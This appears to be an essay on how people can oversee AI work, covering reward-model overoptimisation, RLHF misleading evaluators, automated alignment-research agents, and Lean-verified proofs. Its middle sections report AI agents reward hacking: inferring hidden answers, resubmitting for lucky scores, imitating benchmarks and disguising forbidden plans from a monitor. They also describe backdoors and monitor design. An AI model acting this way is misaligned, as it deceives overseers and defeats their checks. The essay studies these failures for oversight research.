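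Another commenter describes an overseer who asks an AI for a problem, fixes it and asks again. This improves the program, but the overseer also needs a reason to stop. Suppose half of all programs of a certain kind have a serious flaw, and a critic finds it 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the critic finds nothing, the chance of a flaw is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5} \approx 17\%$$

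A second critic that also finds nothing lowers the chance to about 4%, but only if it misses flaws independently of the first.

Nobody can measure that 80% for a type of flaw nobody has thought of. Leike mentions in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that someone who controls only the random numbers in a training run can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. An evaluator who didn't know this could read an AI's training code carefully and still approve it. Leike also concedes that if reviewers can't safely run suspicious code, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding what is wrong with it.

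The overseer needs more assurance when missing a flaw would do more harm. Wentworth says that almost nobody would feel competent to review papers if missing a problem carried a death sentence. Christiano replies that nobody would be competent to write them either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. That seems right for routine work, where the overseer can stop using a system after catching it once. But a meaningful chance of catching fraud gives little assurance when a single missed flaw could do irreversible harm.

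### Selecting for outputs that pass

Even an accurate checker can perform badly when genuine improvements are rare. Suppose an AI produces 10,000 candidate improvements, of which 100 are genuine, and the checker accepts 95% of the genuine ones and 2% of the flawed ones. The share of accepted candidates that are genuine is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 100}{0.95 \times 100 + 0.02 \times 9{,}900} = \frac{95}{293} \approx 32\%$$

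Suppose the AI learns during training what the checker looks for, and the checker's wrong-acceptance rate rises to 20%. The checker then accepts 1,980 flawed candidates and the same 95 genuine ones, so only about 5% of what it accepts is genuine. As with the checker that rewarded the word "python", the error rate measured before training would not have predicted this.

Picking the highest-scoring candidate also favours the checker's mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, start with a simple case where the score is true quality $X$ plus an independent error $Z$. If both follow a normal distribution with mean zero, the expected quality of a candidate with score $s$ is

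$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = s\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

If quality and error vary equally, a candidate is on average half as good as its score suggests. Higher scores still mean better candidates in this case, but the results of the researchers' experiments were worse.

They studied reward models, the models that stand in for human raters in RLHF. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) replaced the human raters, and its scores served as the ground truth. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and tracked how the large one scored the results. They used reinforcement learning and "best-of-$n$",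 in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the small reward model picks one.

The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. The formulas that fitted the large model's score were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far optimisation has moved the language model's answers from their original distribution. The constant $\alpha$ reflects the early benefit of optimisation, and $\beta$ reflects the growing damage. With best-of-$n$, the true score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. The researchers chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

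Gao and colleagues think the decline happens mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length even when answers are far too long. Larger reward models and more data reduced the damage, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The language models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and the researchers warn that their formulas may fail for systems that can. The experiment also could not capture cases where people's labels differ from what they really want.

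Later work found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods that train a language model on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. Correcting for the length of answers did not cure the problem. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter model as the human and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best attainable gain in true quality grows roughly as

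$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the overseer allows. Once $K$ passes $\log M$, optimising harder brings no benefit and may do harm. More data helps very slowly: taken literally, the formula means that doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would require a trillion.

### Training that misleads human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* looked for a similar effect with real people. The researchers recruited 35 people to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes for each. Ten students with experience of Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators saw outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. These are their wrong-acceptance rates on questions that the model got wrong both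 before and after training:

| Task | Reward during training | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Reward model trained on judgements of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Reward model trained on general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from after RLHF (558 seconds on average, compared with 540), so they were not being lazier. Those programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the evaluators wrote. In the question task, the model had become better at inventing evidence, such as statistics that made a wrong answer look authoritative.

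The cause of this is now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. They reran one experiment with corrections and found no evidence for the original claims. According to a commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original study's lead author, Jiaxin Wen, maintains that the setup was realistic.

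The critique does not change the fact that evaluators accepted more wrong outputs from these particular models, so the study is still some evidence that training on a faulty reward can make errors harder for people to spot. It is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect, particularly because the one experiment the critics reran failed to replicate.

The programming benchmark also came with its own tests, about 34 per problem. Without them, the researchers could have mistaken a 14.3-percentage-point rise in human approval of the programs for a real improvement.

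## Judging by results

Whether a program passes a test doesn't depend on how convincing its code looks. An overseer can rely on test results and ignore the AI's reasoning when the results arrive before the decision is due, a failed trial does little harm, and the test measures what the overseer wants.

Games meet all three conditions. A game of Go is over in a few hours, a loss costs almost nothing, and winning is the whole aim. Players can also repeat the test, which matters because one result can mislead, as it could with move 37. Chess ratings give an idea of how much repetition it takes. Under the Elo system, a player rated $d$ points above an opponent should score on average

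$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. A 75-point lead gives 0.61. If there were no draws, the weaker player would often be level or ahead after ten games, and it would take about 100 games before a 61% score was clearly more than luck.

Most improvements fail at least one of the conditions. A company that wants a battery to last twenty years can't wait twenty years to find out whether it does, and running a new reactor to see whether it melts down would be too dangerous. Choosing the right measure can also be hard. *Superhuman Isn't Well Specified* gives the example of a persuasive AI that is superhuman at getting people to donate $5 but worse than a human at getting them to join a monastery. Counting small donations would provide little evidence of whether the same AI could persuade someone to go to rehab.

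### Tests that depend on human experts

Some tests appear to measure results but actually compare the AI with human opinion. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, argues that these tests stop working once a system is better than the best humans. Suppose researchers in 1970 had measured chess programs by asking grandmasters to grade the moves. This would have worked for decades, because the programs were weaker than the graders. By the late 1990s the grandmasters' preferred moves were no longer always the winning ones, and ten years later their grades would have been meaningless. Chess avoided this problem because programs can play each other.

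Medicine has no such competition. Developers often test diagnostic AIs on scans that experts have labelled, so if an AI finds a cancer that no human can see, the test counts the finding as a mistake.

A simple model suggests when this matters most. Suppose each scan needs a yes-or-no answer, the experts' labels are right with probability $a$, the AI is right with probability $p$, and their mistakes are independent. The AI's expected score is

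$$ap + (1-a)(1-p)$$

If the labels are 90% accurate, an AI that is also 90% accurate scores 82%, and a perfect AI scores 90%. The test still ranks these two correctly. But an AI that copied the experts' labels, mistakes included, would score 100% and beat the perfect AI. AIs that learn from expert labels probably copy some of the experts' mistakes, so Manheim's worry is realistic. Still, human-graded tests don't become useless as soon as an AI is more accurate than the graders.

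Doctors could settle the matter by checking which patients develop visible cancer a year later, but Manheim doubts that anyone would bother. Treatments are even harder to judge this way. If an AI recommends a drug that doctors think is wrong for the patient, they won't prescribe it, so they never find out whether the AI was right. A clinical trial would provide that evidence, but doctors would first have to believe that the treatment was safe enough to try.

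Even a good measure of results covers only the conditions tested. Manheim says that self-driving cars have fewer accidents than human drivers, which is a real outcome. But the cars keep to the speed limit, so nobody knows whether they would be safer than humans at much higher speeds.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Results can show that a system is better without explaining why. If overseers could learn the system's ideas, they might be able to judge its next output before the results arrive. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this in chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned the game by playing against itself, and its superhuman strength was already well established.

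To choose a move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with ones it rejected. At each position, the activity inside one layer of its neural network is a long list of numbers, $z$. They looked for a list of weights $v$, most but not all of them zero, such that

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every } t \le T$$

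where $z_t^{+}$ is the activity $t$ moves into the preferred continuation and $z_t^{-}$ is the activity at the same point in a rejected one. Such a $v$ picks out something that the preferred line has more of. If AlphaZero's plan was to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. The researchers called each $v$ a concept. They concentrated on positions where AlphaZero disagreed with a version of itself that was 75 Elo points weaker, since these were likely to involve ideas it had learned late in training.

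Many of these concepts were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. To test whether a concept could be taught, they took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely agreed with the final version on positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions, tested it on others, and compared it with versions trained on random positions. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts.

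The second filter was for novelty. The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and found the main directions in which the activity varied in each set. They then tried to rebuild each concept from the first $k$ directions of each set:

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{\text{human}}\Big\|^2 \;-\; \min_{\gamma}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{\text{AlphaZero}}\Big\|^2$$

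A positive result means AlphaZero's games describe the concept better than human games do. The researchers kept a concept only if the result was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed another 27.1%.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts, without ever being told what the concepts were.

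| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved it somewhere a pawn could attack it, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This detour, which looks like a waste of time, drew the pawn forward and weakened the protection around Black's king. That made it worthwhile for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later, which would have lost if the pawn had not moved.

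Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems right. It had only four players and no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and the players may have learned only to look for stranger moves. Still, the study is some evidence that experts can pick up ideas from a superhuman system by studying examples, even when nobody can put the ideas into words.

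The grandmaster study is weaker evidence about oversight. The researchers marked every answer against AlphaZero's choice, so the grandmasters were learning to agree with AlphaZero and never had to catch it making a mistake. Researchers could test whether grandmasters can catch mistakes by mixing in plausible plans that lose and seeing whether the grandmasters reject them.

Some of what a strong system has learned may also be hard to express in human concepts. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another neural network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers that make it play so well.

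### Nine AI agents and one score

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents did research on AI safety and their progress was measured by a score. The agents had to work out how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The strong model had to learn which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR), where 1 means the whole gap has closed.

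In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two of them spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. The team then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent could write code, train models and share its findings with the others. It sent its predictions to a separate server, which held the correct answers and returned a PGR. After five days and 800 total hours of work, the agents reached 0.97. The whole effort cost about $18,000.

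Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) acknowledges that the problem suited this approach unusually well. A training run took less than two hours, a bad idea wasted little money, and the server could score any idea automatically. The automatic score was the weak point, because the researchers wanted a method that would help people supervise future AIs, and a high PGR on one set of chatbot answers is only a rough indication that a method will do so.

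The 0.97 is also probably somewhat too high, because the agents could submit as often as they liked and so were choosing methods by their scores on the test itself. If 500 equally good methods were each scored with a random error of 0.03 (one standard deviation), the best score would be about 0.09 too high on average. An effect of that size could not explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, but it is a good reason to try the winning methods on something new.

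The researchers tested two of the best methods on judging mathematical answers and computer programs, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods themselves. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programs, which was still about twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results worse on programs. It relied heavily on what the strong model could already do without training, and the model was much weaker at judging programs.

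Wen and colleagues next tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and it improved the result by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had reached 0.78 on the original task, so the method that scored 0.97 may not have had a production trial. The method they tried uses the strong model's preferences to work out which of the weak model's labels are probably wrong. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to help much. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked the model for its preferences in too simple a way, and one failed attempt doesn't rule that out, but the agents' success remains unproven for the kind of model Anthropic sells.

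### High scores for the wrong reason

Some of the agents reward hacked. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it ignored the weak model and had the strong one pick the most common answer. On the programming task, an agent ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others kept whichever training run had scored well by chance, or worked out some of the hidden answers from small changes in their scores.

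The experiment was meant as practice for tasks where people can't check the answer. Running a program is a good way to find out whether it works, but a method that depends on checking the answer is useless for those tasks. PGR scores could not be used to distinguish such a method from a real solution.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, although they had worked hard to remove patterns that the agents could exploit. When they fixed one, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed about ten in hundreds of hours of work. The researchers disqualified the entries in which they caught cheating, and used the chat task for the main competition because it was harder to cheat on.

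An ordinary second test might have missed some of the tricks. The researchers had set aside harder mathematics and programming questions, but the methods that exploited patterns in the data also worked on those questions, which contained the same patterns. A second test is useful only if it removes whatever the method exploits, and the overseer may not know what that is.

### "Alien science"

Anthropic warns that AI research could become an "alien science", in which models produce ideas and results that humans can no longer verify. Wen and colleagues think this could happen if training rewards only results, because models would get no reward for keeping their ideas understandable. They suggest also training the models to produce work that people can follow.

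The researchers say this hasn't happened yet. They describe some of the agents' ideas as alien, but say they spent far less time understanding and checking the solutions than they would have spent coming up with them. This supports Leike's view that checking research is easier than doing it, although the evidence is only the impression of a group of researchers that includes Leike.

Their example of an alien idea is also less alien than it seems. The method, called "overlap density", selects training examples whose weak labels fit well with the strong model's internal representation of the data. Sixteen months earlier, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) had used the same name for a related idea. It described looking for examples that contain both an easy pattern, which the weak model can use, and a hard one, which only the strong model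 can learn. The weak model labels these examples fairly accurately because of the easy pattern, so the strong model can use them to learn the hard one. The two methods differ, and the agents may or may not have known of the earlier work, but an idea can surprise an overseer simply because the overseer hasn't read related research.

### Ten alignment failures and a hidden test

A follow-up in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used much more careful tests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, and each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

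The researchers fixed the measure in advance. For each failure they chose three to five benchmarks, and for each benchmark $b$ they calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the training had closed:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, combines the shares of the gap a method closed on each benchmark using a geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers together and takes the appropriate root. If a method closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, an ordinary average would give it 60%, but the geometric mean gives it zero. An agent therefore couldn't win by doing well on the easy benchmarks and ignoring the rest. In the paper's first version, the best methods closed from 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, to 96%, for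 reward hacking.

Using several benchmarks mattered a great deal. When agents worked on prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model reads) with only one benchmark, their winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third (−11.9%). When some benchmarks for harmful requests were used alone, methods also scored well by making the model refuse almost everything, including harmless requests. A separate check for unnecessary refusals caught these methods.

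The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's other abilities, but this check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores on following precise instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each drop was small enough to pass, but all ten scores are unlikely to have fallen by chance. The first version of the paper said the methods preserved general capability, and the later version says they "largely" preserved it.

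#### Keeping a test back

Each failure also had a benchmark that the agents never saw. The researchers stored it under a separate user account that the agents had no permission to read, and they required the agents to submit trained models instead of lists of answers. For all ten failures, the method that scored highest on the visible benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden one.

The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it could no longer give an unbiased estimate of how well the chosen methods worked. They therefore tested those methods with Petri, a tool in which one AI invents situations to provoke bad behaviour and another grades the conversation. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every kind of failure. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran and graded these audits, and another Claude model had designed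 the methods, so the two models could miss the same problems.

Petri's scores, where lower is safer, also hint at how far to trust a high ranking on the benchmarks. For deception, the untrained model got 7.5, a method near the bottom of the agents' ranking got 8.1, one near the middle got 5.4, and the winner got 5.7. For prompt injection, the middle method got 2.5 and the winner 2.1. Most of the benefit came from reaching the middle of the ranking, which is roughly what one would expect if the agents had begun to exploit peculiarities of the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues are cautious about this interpretation because they examined only four methods for each of two failures, and the small models may have had no room to improve further.

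#### Other models and human competitors

The chosen methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. This is better evidence of generality than the April experiment provided, but even the larger models were small by current standards.

In a separate trial on a production-scale model, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours and with about 2,400 examples, it brought that version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. However, Sonnet 5 was trying to improve this same score, which came from Petri, so the trial lacked the independent audit that made the main experiment convincing.

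Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with people. They paid 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents off with a human idea didn't help them.

The comparison wasn't fair, and Chen and colleagues don't present it as fair. The humans never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Scoring by geometric mean also disadvantaged anyone with a single attempt, because failing on one benchmark made the overall score zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on other abilities. The result is good evidence that many attempts with feedback can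 beat one careful attempt without it, but much weaker evidence that the agents have better ideas.

#### Looking at the method

Even with these tests, the researchers inspected how the agents got their results. Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, and it couldn't change the paper after seeing the score. One AI monitor read the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark questions, and another checked that the paper matched the code. After the runs, a third monitor looked for cheating in the agents' actions and written reasoning.

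The researchers excluded 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. Some agents made training data that imitated the benchmarks, and some tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the monitor would miss it. Only one of the 39 runs reached the top three for its failure, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

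The true rate could be higher than 2.4%, since that figure counts only the cheating the monitor caught. Claude Opus 4.8, the model doing the research, also confirmed the suspected cases. Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a system more intent on a high score might tamper with the scoring itself.

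## Judging by formal proof

Unlike a benchmark, a proof can cover every case at once. But people checking a long proof can miss an error, particularly if the author knows the subject better than they do. With a proof assistant, the author writes the proof in a formal language, and a program checks that every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic.

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, calls Lean the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. In Lean, a statement is a *type*, and a proof of it is an object of that type, in the way that 7 is an object of the type "whole number". A proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. So if $f$ is a proof that P implies Q, and $a$ is a proof of P, then $f(a)$ is a proof of Q:

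$$\frac{f : P \to Q \qquad a : P}{f(a) : Q}$$

If $a$ proves anything other than P, however similar, the types don't match and Lean rejects the step. The *kernel*, a small program at the centre of Lean, checks every proof using this rule and a few others. The rest of Lean helps people write proofs. A bug there does little harm, because the finished proof still has to pass the kernel.

An overseer therefore has to trust the kernel and understand the statement of the theorem, but nobody has to follow the steps of the proof or trust whoever found them.

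Formal proofs used to take too much work to help overseers much. Hales's project to formally prove the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In 2026 AI systems became able to do this work. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days and came to 13 million lines. An overseer who receives a theorem from an AI can now reasonably ask for a formal proof with it.

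### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes information about the prime numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. According to the hypothesis, all its other zeros lie on a single line in the complex plane:

$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\}\;\Longrightarrow\;\operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12$$

Computers had checked more than ten trillion of these zeros and found every one on the line, but no amount of testing could rule out a counterexample further along.

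On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His written version ran to more than 250,000 pages and he thought it unfit to publish, so he posted a four-page note and an archive of Lean code instead. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines, some 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments. *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) estimates that reading it at an ordinary speed would take more than 13 working years.

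Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. He also worked for the company whose AI had produced it, and that company had gone public the day before. These facts might have made a human referee more cautious, but they did not affect the kernel's check of the proof.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, had compiled the whole archive by late afternoon on the day of the release. According to his *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a separate kernel, nanoda, then accepted the full proof in less than 28 minutes. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the statement and the proof were both correct.

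Alpöge's archive proved five theorems: the Riemann hypothesis and four versions of a generalisation to related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Luke Sernau and other Anthropic staff then used Claude to rewrite the proof of all five much more briefly. They released the result on 25 November in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that six kernels had accepted the compact edition by the next day. The five theorem statements in that edition were identical to the originals, so nobody had to judge them again.

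### Kevin Buzzard's four questions

Lean code that compiles may still not prove the theorem in the announcement. Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on the Xena blog. It gives four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one written by AI:

- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
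- Does the code compile?
- Does the code prove the stated theorem?
- Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

Whether the statements match still takes people who understand the mathematics. Programs do nearly all the work on the other questions.

#### Matching the statements

Fermat's Last Theorem states that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. Buzzard shows a Lean version that looks right but lets $a$, $b$ and $c$ be Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. Since $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, this version is false.

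This mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. If the author had accidentally required $n$ to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no values would qualify, and a one-line proof would pass all the kernel's checks.

Alpöge used a statement of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described it the year before, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit his proof. The experts had to get small details right. For example, the zeta function is undefined at $s=1$, but every function in Lean needs a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one. Its statement of the hypothesis excludes $s=1$, so the assigned value doesn't affect it.

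There is also a way to avoid relying on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. Maier notes that Alpöge's proof, combined with an existing formalisation, yields Robin's inequality, which is true exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is:

$$\sigma(n) < e^{\gamma}\, n \ln\ln n \quad \text{for every whole number } n > 5040$$

Here $\sigma(n)$ is the sum of the numbers that divide $n$, and $\gamma$ is a constant, about 0.577. Someone with a modest mathematical education can compare this statement with its Lean version.

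Other statements are much harder to check. In October the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The file containing the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and thought the strongest evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it. If a faulty definition had left a group off the list, the formal statement would have been false and the system could not have proved it. But a definition that was too broad would have made the statement easier to prove, so this evidence can't rule out every mistake.

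An overseer can also wrongly assume that a paper's Lean code proves its main theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers that month, many with Lean code. Out of 290 theorems with such code, Buzzard counted about 38 where the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. In one paper with a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, the Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main results.

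Even when the formal theorem is the right one, the written argument published with it may be wrong. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen examined OpenAI's September result about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow and found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. Alpöge avoided this problem by not publishing a written proof.

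#### Compiling the code

Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem inside a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. His machine quickly ran out of memory. He refused to vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Ideally, someone other than the company would have supplied the computer that checked its proof. This hardly mattered for the Riemann proof, because dozens of people compiled the code and got identical output.

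#### Proving the stated theorem

Lean code could give the name "Riemann hypothesis" to something trivial and then prove that. To rule this out, volunteers wrote the real statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib. Two independent programs compared that statement with Alpöge's theorem and found them to be the same.

An author could also cheat by adding an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Someone who added the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom could then prove it in one line. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and Alpöge's five theorems depend only on the three standard ones. These let a proof treat statements that imply each other as equal, treat equivalent objects as equal, and pick an element from any collection that isn't empty.

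#### Bugs in the kernel

A kernel with a bug might accept a false proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that such bugs were very rare for years, until AI models became good at finding them in 2026. People then worried that an AI agent might look for a bug instead of proving the theorem, which would be reward hacking. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to.

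The usual protection is to check the proof with several kernels written by different people in different programming languages. These kernels are less likely to share a bug than copies of one AI model are to share a mistake. But they all use Lean's logic, and a flaw in that logic could make them all accept a false proof. Breitner therefore wrote a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, assuming set theory is sound. It accepted the Riemann proof, as did a similar checker called con-ron.

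These checks ran on an exported copy of the proof that contained no running code, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered with them.

### A written proof released the same day

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted another proposed proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo. Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, describes it as entirely human work. The mathematician Brian Conrad had studied it closely for months and given extensive feedback, and it was "so far looking good". Vakil did not claim the proof was correct, and he asked readers to check it quickly.

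Torres reports that about eight hours later Vakil added a note that several people had found problems in the draft with the help of different AI models.

A group of about ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean. According to McBurnett, they found 293 statements that were false as printed. Some of these may be slips that Masullo could correct. The group also showed that the whole argument depends on one step equivalent to the hypothesis, so proving that step would be as hard as proving the hypothesis.

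By then Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, so testing Masullo's conclusion on examples could never have exposed the faults in his argument.

Alpöge could offer certainty within a day because his proof was in Lean. Readers of Masullo's draft had to find the gaps first, and months of expert attention had not been enough. The comparison doesn't show that AI proofs are more reliable than human ones, since the AI-written prose that Alpöge kept back would probably have been far harder to referee than Masullo's draft.

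### Truth and understanding

Four days after the announcement, Buzzard told a reporter, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett). Mathematicians and philosophers disagree about whether a certified proof that nobody understands counts as progress.

In *After Math* (September 2026), the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that formal proof is not enough. They distinguish a *logical* proof, a valid chain of steps that a machine can check, from an *intelligible* proof, which contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp, share and use elsewhere. The two used to go together, because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without some grasp of the ideas. AI can now produce logical proofs that are not intelligible.

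They accept that a Lean proof makes a result certain, and call OpenAI's proof for Navier–Stokes a genuine and important contribution. But they think it only answers the question, whereas a solution must also be intelligible. They point out that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for each of seven famous problems, wants proofs for the understanding they provide as well as the certainty.

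After the Riemann announcement, De Toffoli and Duede added in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof ordinarily lets mathematicians check a result without taking anyone's word for it. This objection seems weaker, because anyone with a large enough computer can run the Lean checks, and someone who reads a 940-page proof usually takes other people's theorems on trust.

In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao argues that once a proof has been found and verified, mathematicians still want someone to explain it clearly, others to absorb it into their own work, and the result eventually to become part of the standard theory. He calls this later work *digestion* and expects AI to produce proofs faster than people can digest them. As a rule of thumb, he says authors who can't give a clear, expert-level talk on a result shouldn't publish it, even if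 a computer has verified the proof. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published on the day of Alpöge's release, he ranked the Riemann proof as the least digested of three new AI-assisted results.

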